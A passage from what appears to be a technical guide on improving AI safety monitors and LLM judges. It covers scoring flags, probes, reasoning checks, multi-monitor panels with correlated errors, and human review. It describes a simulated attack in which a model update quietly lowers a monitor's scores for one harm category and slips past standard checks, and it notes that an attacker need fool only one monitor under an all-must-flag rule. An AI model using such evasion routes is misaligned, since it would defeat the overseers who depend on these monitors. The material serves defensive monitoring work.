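In the running example, suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 seeds and the deployer wants to halve the false-alarm rate. If the deployer dropped flags at random, about 45 seeds would stay flagged, and usually between 36 and 54. A higher count after raising the threshold suggests that the score ranks flags correctly, and a lower count suggests that it is inverted. If the count falls inside the range, any signal is too weak to detect with 100 seeds, and the deployer should treat the score as uninformative until a larger test shows otherwise.

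The AUROC over all traffic can't replace this comparison, because it mostly reflects the verdict and is insensitive to shifts. Across all the layers examined in Shire and Kim's first group of tests, Duan's AUROC criteria detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting the stored harmless prompts that reached the old threshold detected 93.6% of those cases.

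The seeds should cover every category of harm the monitor is meant to detect, with a separate count for each. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and lowers the scores for only one category. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack worked in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC criteria or a check on harmless scores. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three successful attempts.

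## Getting a usable score from another signal

If no threshold does better than dropping flags at random, the deployer can keep the monitor's verdicts and rank them by another signal. The options differ in the access they need, how much they cost to run, and how many labelled examples they need for setup.

| New signal | Access | Extra running cost | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the verdict | Log-probabilities or weights | None | For testing only |
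| Differently worded rating | The prompt | None if it replaces the old rating | For testing only |
| Agreement among repeated runs | Ability to rerun the monitor | About ten calls per item | For testing only |
| Consistency of the written reasoning | The judge's reasoning | No extra calls | Hundreds |
| A separate model that predicts errors | Inputs and verdicts | Up to one more model call | Thousands, possibly from public datasets |
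| A probe on the monitor's internal state | Weights | Very small | Thousands |

### Raw probabilities

*Auditing the Judge* shows how much ranking ability a deployer can lose by storing only the verdict. Three open models solved maths problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The bare verdict separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70, while the probability the model gave to "yes" reached 0.70 to 0.87. Both scores put two answers with different verdicts in the same order, so the whole gain comes from ranking answers with the same verdict, which a score with no information can't do. The figures don't separate the gain among flagged answers from the gain among passed ones.

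These probabilities were useful even though 68% to 96% of them lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Exact ties were common, and in one setting 173 answers shared a single value. But no more than two answers ever tied at the cutoff for the lowest-scoring 5%, so a deployer could still have picked out that group. Using only the twenty most likely tokens, as some commercial interfaces require, changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001.

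Some interfaces return no log-probabilities. Qi and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models gave none in March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models returned none whenever reasoning was on.

### A differently worded question

A deployer who can change only the prompt can ask for the rating on another scale. Dai and Wang compared scales using metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when a model's confidence captures all the information that its answers contain about right and wrong. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and separated right from wrong answers worst for every model. The gains from the 0–20 scale were modest, and the ratings already carried information, so these results don't show that a new scale would help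 when ratings carry none.

A score from a new wording also needs its own test. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. Right answers scored 1 point, wrong answers −2 and passes 0. The pairwise rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

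Under those rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the same model passed.

### Repeated sampling

Running the monitor ten times and counting its flags gives a score from 0 to 10. Ghosh and colleagues compared this kind of agreement with stated confidence and with a probe, on 842 factual and mathematical questions. They measured resolution:

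resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)²

The sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, n_k is the size of group k, a_k is its accuracy, N is the total number of answers and a is the overall accuracy. A flat score has a resolution of zero because every group has the same accuracy. The models were right 28% of the time, so a perfect score would have had a resolution of 0.202. Agreement among ten samples reached 0.064, the probe 0.052 and stated confidence 0.032.

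Stated confidence nevertheless had the lowest calibration error, at 3.7% compared with 7.0% for agreement. After recalibration, the stated confidence scores all stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%, which kept the error low but did little to distinguish one answer from another. A deployer who picked the signal with the lowest calibration error would have chosen the one that was worst at ranking answers.

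A deployer who only wants to order the flags can rerun the monitor on just the flagged requests. In the running example, ten extra runs on each of the 2,090 flagged requests add 20,900 calls a day, or about 21%. Ten extra runs on all 100,100 daily requests would make the total number of calls eleven times as large.

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong verdict. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 samples on hard science and maths questions, treats a model's agreement with itself as a weak but positive sign of correctness, whose value depends on the model and the range of possible answers. A monitor has only two possible answers, and some monitors, like the image-and-text guard described earlier, rarely change theirs when rerun, so it is worth rerunning a few hundred flags first to see whether the counts vary.

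### VERDI: checking the reasoning against the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning may contradict itself on the way to a wrong verdict. VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, looks for such contradictions in text the judge has already produced. It suits judges that compare claims with a source, and it works like this:

1. The prompt divides the task into sub-checks. The judge lists the claims, compares each with the source, labels it "verified", "fabricated" or "not found", and then gives its verdict.
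2. Software computes step–verdict alignment, the share of reasoning steps with a conclusion of their own that support the final verdict. It recognises conclusions by keywords or with a small language model that runs on an ordinary processor.
3. It computes the claim margin, the share of claims on the majority side. This is 1 if all claims point the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
4. It searches the source for every passage that the judge quotes. A quotation counts as found if at least 80% of its words match, and longer quotations count for more. The result is the evidence grounding score.
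5. A logistic regression combines these three numbers with four simple counts: words, hedging words, negations and quotations. Its output is the estimated probability that the verdict is right.

The regression has the form

P(verdict right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w1x1 + … + w7x7)))

where the x's are the seven features, each in standard deviations from its mean, and the weights come from labelled verdicts. On a rubric about the accuracy of claims, the weight for alignment was 0.52. An alignment one standard deviation higher therefore multiplied the odds of a right verdict by e^0.52, or about 1.7.

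Take the example in the paper, in which a judge checks a generated description of a job applicant against a résumé:

| Claim | Résumé | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of Python | "Python 2019–2024" | Verified |
| Led a team of 12 | No mention | Fabricated |
| Certified cloud architect | Certificate from 2023 | Verified |

The judge answers "no", meaning the description is not accurate. One of the three steps supports that answer, so the alignment is 1/3. The paper gives 2/3, which doesn't fit its own definition. Two of the three claims are on the same side, so the margin is 2/3. The paper counts two of the three quotations as found, so the grounding score is also 2/3.

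The verdict is right, although these numbers make it look doubtful. The rubric requires a "no" if even one claim is fabricated. Safety monitors often follow the same rule, since one harmful action among twenty makes a whole transcript harmful. A correct flag on that transcript could have an alignment of 1/20, while a correct pass would have an alignment of 1. A regression fitted to flags and passes together might mainly learn to distinguish the two verdicts. To order a review queue, the deployer should fit the regression to flags alone.

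### How well VERDI ranks verdicts

The judges' own token probabilities were a weak baseline on the public tests because they were saturated for GPT-4.1-mini and inverted for the three Qwen3.5 models. The table gives correctness AUROCs over all verdicts.

| Judge and task | Token probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, news summaries | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.737 |
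| GPT-4.1-mini, biomedical claims | 0.511 | 0.910 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, summaries and Wikipedia claims | 0.32–0.49 | 0.56–0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claims about job seekers | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, exaggerated promises | 0.602 | 0.459 |

The last two rows come from a production system at Indeed, the job-search company where all three authors work. Its data are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge there, sending 17% to 23% of verdicts on three rubrics to human review caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Reviewing the same number of verdicts at random would have caught 17% to 23%. The researchers chose the cutoff that best separated right from wrong verdicts, so a deployer should expect to catch a somewhat smaller share of errors on new cases.

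VERDI ranked verdicts slightly worse than chance on the rubric for exaggerated promises. That task has no list of facts to verify, so the judge's reasoning has little structure to measure. Asking the judge for its confidence worked better, with an AUROC of 0.735.

A judge can also reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. On the Wikipedia claims, 59% of the errors had an alignment of 0.8 or more. A check for self-contradiction can't detect these errors, but a second judge or a person might, so Qi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no signal computed afterwards could.

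It's also unclear how much the three main measures contribute. On Indeed's data, the four simple counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, against 0.832 for all seven features. Weights fitted to that data scored only 0.517 on news summaries, so a deployer can't reuse weights from another task.

Switching to sub-checks can change the verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 10 percentage points on four of Indeed's rubrics but fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on another, a drop the paper attributes to outdated labels. A deployer who wants to keep the verdicts unchanged can apply VERDI to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which worked about as well on the public summaries and Wikipedia claims.

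### A separate model that predicts the monitor's errors

Some deployers can see only the monitor's verdict, and privacy rules may forbid their staff to read the traffic. For this situation, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate "correctness models" to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. They ran 13 public safety datasets through three open guard models and recorded whether each verdict matched the dataset's label. A correctness model then learned to predict whether they matched from the input and the verdict. The researchers held out one dataset at a time for testing, so each test used data from a source the correctness model had not seen.

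Among the models that produced a score, a fine-tuned Phi-4 was the best at ranking, with AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.781. Its probabilities were much less reliable. Even the lowest calibration error in the study, for Phi-4 on GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts, was 0.206. A deployer could sort by such a score but couldn't use it in a cost rule or to estimate the monitor's accuracy.

Sorting verdicts by score was quite useful on its own. With the best correctness model for each guard, a deployer could accept the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of verdicts at an error rate of 10%. Accepting all verdicts would have meant error rates of 33% to 44%.

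GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples, was better still at spotting wrong verdicts, up to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the guard is always right. However, the interface returned only its yes-or-no answer, so it couldn't order a queue. Since a guard has only two possible verdicts, predicting that a flag is wrong amounts to judging the request harmless, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, better monitor.

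These AUROCs pool flags with passes, so they partly reflect which kind of verdict the correctness model scores higher. The guards in this study missed about half of the harmful inputs but flagged at most a tenth of the harmless ones, so scoring flags above passes would often have raised the AUROC on benchmarks full of attacks, though it would lower it on benign traffic. A deployer has to measure the AUROC among flags alone before using such a score to rank them.

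### One probe for flags and another for passes

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, fit one probe to the classifier's flags and another to its passes, because a wrong flag blocks something harmless while a wrong pass lets something harmful through. Each probe takes the classifier's internal state at the moment of the verdict, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, and estimates the chance that the verdict conflicts with the deployer's written policy. If that chance exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

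The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, which applied the policy to 28,130 prompt-reply pairs from two datasets and agreed with human annotators on 92% to 93% of them. The researchers used 45% of each dataset for training, 35% for calibration and 20% for testing, and kept all replies to the same prompt in the same set. They repeated this with ten random splits for each of three classifiers.

The probes reached AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.961, with calibration errors of only 0.011 to 0.014. Part of the difference from CorrectGuard must come from the probes' easier test, since their training and test items came from the same datasets. Two probes agreed with the policy more often than one in all 60 comparisons, with average gains of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

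These AUROCs also pool flags and passes, but other results show that the probes can separate correct flags from false alarms. On one dataset, WildGuard flagged 12.0% of harmless items before correction and 6.7% after. Reversing passes can only add false alarms, so the probe for flags must have removed at least 44% of the original false alarms. The probes for passes recovered 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had missed.

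The classifiers' scores lacked most of this information. For Llama-Guard-3 on the same dataset, the probe on internal activations recovered 70% of the missed items, compared with 22% for a similar probe that read only the score. Most of the missed items had received confident "safe" verdicts. A deployer who doesn't want software to reverse verdicts can use the estimates only to rank them.

The probes also reproduce the disagreements between their labeller, GPT-5-Nano, and human annotators. WildGuard's accuracy against human labels on the second dataset fell from 98.7% to 95.7% after correction. WildGuard had trained on much of that dataset, which inflated the 98.7%, but the correction still made it agree less with the annotators and more with GPT-5-Nano.

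### Internal signals of judges

Probes can also rank the verdicts of language-model judges, if the deployer has the judges' weights. *Auditing the Judge* compares the judge's probability of "yes" with the output of a probe, a small neural network that reads 32 of the judge's attention heads (the components that pass information between words). Trained on several thousand labelled answers, the probe had a higher AUROC than the probability of "yes" in five of six settings.

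If a reviewer has time for only 5% of the answers, ranking them by the probe's score finds more errors than ranking them by the judge's own probability. This was true in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. When Gemma 3 judged grade-school maths, the probe's lowest-scoring 5% contained 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for the judge's. For Qwen2.5 on the same problems, the probe found 9.3 points more, although its AUROC was slightly lower than the judge's. AUROC weights every queue size equally, so a deployer should compare scores at the number of items reviewers can read.

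The probe mostly lost this advantage when the researchers trained it on one maths dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the judge's untrained probability beat it in five of six cases. The number format of the weights and the limit on answer length also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found that calibration results also depended on the test set. They trained linear probes on judges' internal states using about 23,000 labelled comparisons of two answers. On JudgeBench, a hard set of comparisons absent from training, the probes were better calibrated than stated confidence or a vote among ten samples for all six standard judges, and they used about a tenth of the computation that sampling did. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated for all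 six, because the judges were right so often that their usual overconfidence did little harm. The study measured calibration, so it doesn't show how well the probes would order a queue.

### The labels a replacement needs

All of these signals need labels, either to fit them or to test whether they work, and correct flags are scarce. In the running example, a deployer who wants 50 correct flags for training has to label about 1,160 flags, then label nearly 1,600 more to run a test that can detect an AUROC of 0.60.

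Seeded positives take less work to get, but if every correct flag in the training data is a seed and every wrong one comes from live traffic, the model can learn to recognise the seeds' style. The deployer can guard against this by writing harmless items in the same style and holding out seeds by a different author for the test.

The new score must then pass the tests that the old one failed by ranking flags better than chance and, at the threshold the deployer intends to use, catching more than random dropping would. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same labels is another good comparison, since detectors of that kind beat language-model judges in Advani's study of false success. In nine of the eleven factual-question settings that Ghosh and colleagues examined, such a classifier matched or beat their probe at the layer where the probe first became useful. Sandoval and Topcu's probes,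 however, recovered more of the missed harm than a text classifier in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

The replacement score can go stale as the old one did, so passing once isn't enough. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic of Llama-Guard-3. After each alarm, they labelled fresh items and refitted the probes, using a median of 600 labels. This restored performance to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 episodes. In the other 21, they used all 1,500 labels allowed without success, and the next step would have been to retrain the classifier itself.

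## Combining several monitors

Verdicts from other monitors can also rank a monitor's flags. Even when two monitors' confidence scores carry no information, the number of monitors that flag a request (zero, one or two) works as a score.

Suppose a second monitor has the same rates as the one in the running example, a 90% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that the two err independently, so a false alarm by one doesn't make a false alarm by the other more likely, and the same goes for misses. Together they would sort a day's requests like this:

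| Monitors that flag | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| One | 18 | 3,920 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1 | 96,040 | 0.001% |

The first monitor alone gives no way to distinguish among its 2,090 flags. The second monitor also flags 121 of those requests, and 81 of them are harmful, compared with only 9 of the other 1,969. This raises the correctness AUROC among the first monitor's flags from 0.5 to 0.94. Each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 45, so two flags multiply them by 2,025, from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 to 1.

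### All, any or most

The deployer can turn the count back into a single verdict by choosing how many flags to require. With independent errors, the options are:

| Rule | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Both of two | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Either of two | 99 | 3,960 | 2.4% |
| All of three | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| At least two of three | 97 | 118 | 45% |
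| Any of three | 99.9 | 5,881 | 1.7% |

Requiring every monitor to flag gives the highest precision, but an attacker can avoid detection by fooling just one of them. Acting on any single flag means the attacker has to fool them all, but it also causes more false alarms. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies the stricter single-flag policy in committees of language models that check database queries and accept a query only when every judge agrees.

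A majority vote of three monitors catches more than a single monitor does and raises about a seventeenth as many false alarms. That result depends heavily on the monitors being independent, which real monitors rarely are.

### Averages and fitted weights

If confidence scores carry no information, averaging them is no better than counting flags. Suppose two monitors both give 0.99 to everything they flag and 0.01 to everything they pass. The average is then 0.99, 0.50 or 0.01, which is the flag count on another scale. If the scores instead vary at random within each verdict, the average can be worse than the count, because the variation can outweigh a verdict. A request that one monitor flags at 0.99 and the other passes at 0.30 averages 0.645, so it ranks above a request that both monitors flag, at 0.61 and 0.62, which averages 0.615.

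Averaging inverted scores can strengthen the inversion. If two scores each have an AUROC of 0.36 among the flags, with independent, normally distributed scatter, their average has an AUROC of about 0.31. This happens because averaging reduces the scatter but keeps the inversion.

If the deployer has labelled items, they can use logistic regression to fit a weight for each monitor's verdict. If the monitors' errors are independent, the right weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which in the example are ln 45 = 3.8 for a flag and ln(0.10 / 0.98) = −2.3 for a pass. Two equally good monitors get equal weights, so the fitted score ranks requests in the same order as the count of flags. Fitting is useful when one monitor is clearly better than another, or when two are near-copies that should count as one.

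Simpler weighting methods may not account for overlap between monitors. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system that detects fraudulent business deposits, combines three models and weights each by how well it performs alone. Under that rule, two nearly identical models would have about twice the influence of one.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) shows that a panel can do better or worse than its best single judge depending on how the judges are weighted. On one of the paper's tasks, the best single judge scored 0.63, a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, and a panel with weights fitted by regression scored 0.65. The paper's method, which chooses the jury as needed, did better than all three.

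### A second monitor that repeats the first one's mistakes

Now suppose the second monitor repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms. If misses are independent, requiring both to flag still keeps 81 catches, but it leaves 1,200 false alarms instead of 40, and precision is 6.3%. A second flag on a request the first monitor has already flagged now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, down from 45. Requiring the second flag is still better than dropping the first monitor's flags at random, which would keep about 55 catches in a queue of the same size (1,281 flags).

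Shared misses similarly weaken the rule of flagging a request when either monitor does. If the second monitor also misses six of the ten harmful requests the first one misses, the rule catches 94 harmful requests instead of 99.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two monitors have error rates p1 and p2 on some class of items, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

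P(both wrong) = p1p2 + ρ√[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

In the 60% case, 0.012 = 0.0004 + 0.0196ρ, so ρ is 0.59. Independent errors would produce only 40 of the 1,200 shared false alarms, and the correlation adds the other 1,160. When errors are this rare, even a moderate correlation of 0.2 would leave about 430 shared false alarms, more than ten times the number under independence.

A deployer can estimate the overlap without labels by running the candidate monitor on one day's flags. About 96% of those flags are false alarms, so the share that the candidate also flags is close to the share of false alarms it repeats. An independent monitor would flag about 121 of the 2,090, and one that repeats 60% of the false alarms would flag about 1,281. A monitor that rarely flags anything would also look independent, so the candidate must also catch seeded positives.

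For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey sampling. The average of k votes, each with error variance σ² and each pair with correlation φ, has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Two monitors whose errors have a correlation of φ = 0.59 count as 1.26 independent votes. As the number of monitors k grows, the effective number of votes n_eff approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such monitors would count as only 1.7. The deployer should measure φ separately on harmful and harmless items, because nearly all errors on live traffic are false alarms, and a single φ from a balanced test set would mix those with misses.

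### Shared errors among language-model judges

*JEV vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All four graded essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. The researchers took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident from each of seven test sets. The language models gave the same wrong answers in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), with 32 to 36 matches out of 36 on each set.

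Some repeats would happen by chance, since a model that often gives a certain grade will sometimes match Jev's mistake. The baseline is therefore based on how often each language model gives that answer for the same criterion and human label. If errors were otherwise independent, about 127 of the 252 verdicts (50%) would have matched.

Choosing the most confident errors exaggerates the overlap. Across all of Jev's errors on these sets, the language models repeated 58% to 68%, depending on the set, against 27% to 54% expected. Some of the errors are also debatable, since raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 from sets with several human raters. This is less of a problem for HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to medical questions, judged against yes-or-no criteria. Physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors chosen from it (Jev's six most confident false positives and six most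 confident false negatives). On those 12, the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

A vote among the language models would have corrected almost none of Jev's confident mistakes. Their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 such mistakes in the seven main sets. The three-model jury was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the nine sets in the study, although the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results. None of these tasks was safety monitoring, but a deployer should expect a vote to leave some of a monitor's most confident false alarms uncorrected.

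Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than combining monitors whose errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. For yes-or-no monitors, this measure would always be 100%, because two wrong verdicts on the same item have to match, so the deployer has to count how often both monitors are wrong on the same item.

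Kohli measured how correlated the errors of nine judges from seven model families were, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges classified whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

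When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best judge's was 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, lowered it to 70.7%. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

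Lowering the correlation may not reduce shared errors much if the new monitor is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 open models to recognise false statements. For one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the running example, correlation accounts for nearly all shared false alarms, so the same drop in correlation would cut them from about 750 to 550, but only if the second monitor's false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

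### Panels that improved on a single judge

A panel can outperform each of its judges even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, found this with 21 judge configurations whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Model family mattered more than in Kohli's panel. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

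A panel is more likely to be less accurate than its best member when that member is much more accurate than the rest, because the weaker votes dilute the strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this with a majority vote of 15 models, which was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a deployer without the answers can't tell which one.

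Combining detectors of harmful content has produced only small gains. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of four language models and fitted a small network to combine the classifiers' outputs. The best combination reached an F1 score of 87.7%, against 86.7% for the best single classifier. Mixtures of Qwen and Llama models tended to do better than pairs from one family.

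Errors overlapped much less in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), in which five models searched security logs for signs of an attack. With one way of presenting the logs, the models produced 37 distinct false positives. Only one came from two models, and none came from three or more, so a majority vote would have removed them all. With another presentation, 19 false positives came from four or more models. The analysis doesn't cover missed attacks, so it doesn't show how many correct detections a majority vote would also have removed.

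### Different evidence instead of more models

Hardly any errors occurred under both presentations of the logs, which suggests that changing what a monitor reads can matter as much as changing the model. If the text or instructions are misleading or incomplete, every monitor that receives them has the same problem.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, traced errors shared by several models in a system that extracts loan conditions from company filings. Four models read the same selected passages under the same rules. About one in twenty of the filings that all four marked as having no qualifying condition did contain one. Gun examined 16 of these misses and found that all of them came from the shared rules, such as which passages the models read or which clauses the prompt asked for, so a fifth model with the same inputs would probably have missed them too.

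*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared new instructions with new evidence as ways to correct answers that models agree on. On three sets of medical questions, 13% to 22% of the answers were wrong when all eight candidates agreed. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving them retrieved counter-evidence was a partial remedy, overturning 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones.

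An AI system's internal activations can serve as a second source of information for monitoring it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's study of defences against jailbreaks, combining a text classifier with a probe, which reads these activations, worked better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them had trained on the same kind of data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that many combinations of a probe and a language model beat either alone. However, combining the probe with a small prompted Gemma model did much worse than using the probe alone, so a second source has to be reasonably good as well as different.

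Account behaviour provides evidence beyond the text of a request. Suppose the service has a signal, such as a burst of similar requests from one account, that is present for 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, whether or not the first monitor flags them. Among the 2,090 flags, it would mark 36 correct ones and 20 false alarms, a precision of 64%. The second monitor that repeats 60% of false alarms catches far more harm alone, but requiring it to flag the request too raises precision only to 6.3%. The account signal would be a poor filter, because it would drop 54 of the 90 correct flags, but using it to order the queue would let reviewers start with a group that has a much higher share of harmful requests.

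Security teams use this approach to detect faint attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a method that adds up weak behavioural signals for each identity, gives rare signals more weight, and passes the totals along links between identities. When attacks were at a tenth of their usual intensity, the method had a recall of 64%, compared with 14% for Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector. In the main tests, a tuned version reached a recall of 67% to 71% with 13 to 19 false positives a day, while a version with learned weights reached 59%.

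Evidence from payment fraud is mixed on whether extra signals improve detection. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) found that signals from the network of transactions improved both precision and recall, by amounts that depended on the signal and the classifier. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), neither network features nor an anomaly detector improved average precision over the full test set. But the anomaly detector helped with cases to which the main model gave middling scores, and the network features helped when the data contained rings of linked accounts. The deployer should therefore choose extra signals for the flags that the existing monitor can't separate, and test them on those flags.

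Social networks also use reports from users, which *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes as one of the two main ways of detecting violations, alongside classifiers. Reports can mislead in both directions. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of data from a question-and-answer site and found that some users with many flags were valuable contributors, while some whom nobody had flagged broke the rules and lost their accounts. A classifier that drew on these patterns identified abusive users with up to 83% accuracy. A private conversation with an AI system often has no bystander to report it, so deployers of safety monitors will usually have to rely more on account data and fixed rules.

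*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that account data such as message timing, network address and group membership can be very accurate for detecting common abuses like spam, where providers have plenty of reliable examples. For other harms, these signals may be so inaccurate that they overwhelm moderators or block innocent content.

### Cost and delay

The combination rule determines how often the second monitor has to run. If both monitors must flag a request, the second runs only on the 2,090 requests the first monitor flagged, which adds 2.1% to the number of calls. If either flag is enough, it has to run on the 98,010 requests the first monitor passed. For a majority of three, the first two monitors run on every request and the third runs only on those where they disagree, about 3,900 a day if errors are independent.

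The number of calls can be a poor guide to cost because prices vary so much between kinds of monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) puts the cost of its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the three language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev and took between 30 and 220 times as long, partly because they made a separate call for every criterion. The combined classifiers in *LLM Safety From Within* cost twice as much to run as a single classifier, but much less than a guard model that generates text.

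When monitors run in parallel, a request waits for the slowest one. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured under 0.1 seconds for small classifiers, up to 3.7 seconds for larger ones and 7.88 seconds for a language model that reasoned first. With the fastest and slowest of these, an "either" rule would make every harmless request wait nearly 8 seconds. A "both" rule that runs the small classifier first would add about 0.26 seconds on average, although the 2% of requests it flags would still wait about 8 seconds.

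## Sending flags to human reviewers

When a monitor raises too many false alarms, the usual remedy is to have people check its flags. Reviewers can overrule wrong verdicts, but uninformative scores can't help the team decide which flags to read first. Reviewing flags also can't raise the catch rate, because the team never sees the harmful requests that the monitor passes. In the running example, the monitor passes 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests. Reading all 98,010 passes at three minutes each would take 4,900 hours a day.

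### How much a team can read

Reviewing the day's 2,090 flags at three minutes each takes about 105 hours, or about 18 people reviewing for six hours each. A service with that many reviewers has little use for a score except to decide which flags wait longest.

Suppose instead that the team has ten hours, enough for 200 flags. If it follows an empty score, it finds about 9 of the 90 flagged harmful requests, and on most days between 4 and 14. With a perfect ranking it would find all 90 in the first four and a half hours. The signals from earlier sections fall in between, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes:

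| How the team picks its 200 flags | Harmful requests found |
|---|---|
| At random, or by an empty score | 9 |
| Flags shared by a second monitor that repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms | 13 |
| Flags from accounts that sent a burst of similar requests | 40 |
| By the informative score described earlier | 46 |
| Flags shared by an independent second monitor | 81 |
| By a perfect ranking | 90 |

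The account signal marks only 56 flags, 36 of them correct. After reading those, the team can review 144 more. It has no reason to prefer one remaining flag over another, so it should choose those 144 at random. User reports can be used the same way, if anyone is in a position to make them.

Ordering flags by severity changes which kinds of harmful requests the team finds, but not necessarily how many. Suppose 200 of the flags concern weapons and are correct as often as the other flags. If the team reads all 200, it will find about 9 harmful requests, the same number as in a random draw of 200 flags, but all 9 will be about weapons. A random draw would usually include only one harmful weapons request or none. Similarly, Deng found that in fraud, a limit on the number of wrong automated decisions doesn't determine how much money is at risk.

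### False alerts in banks

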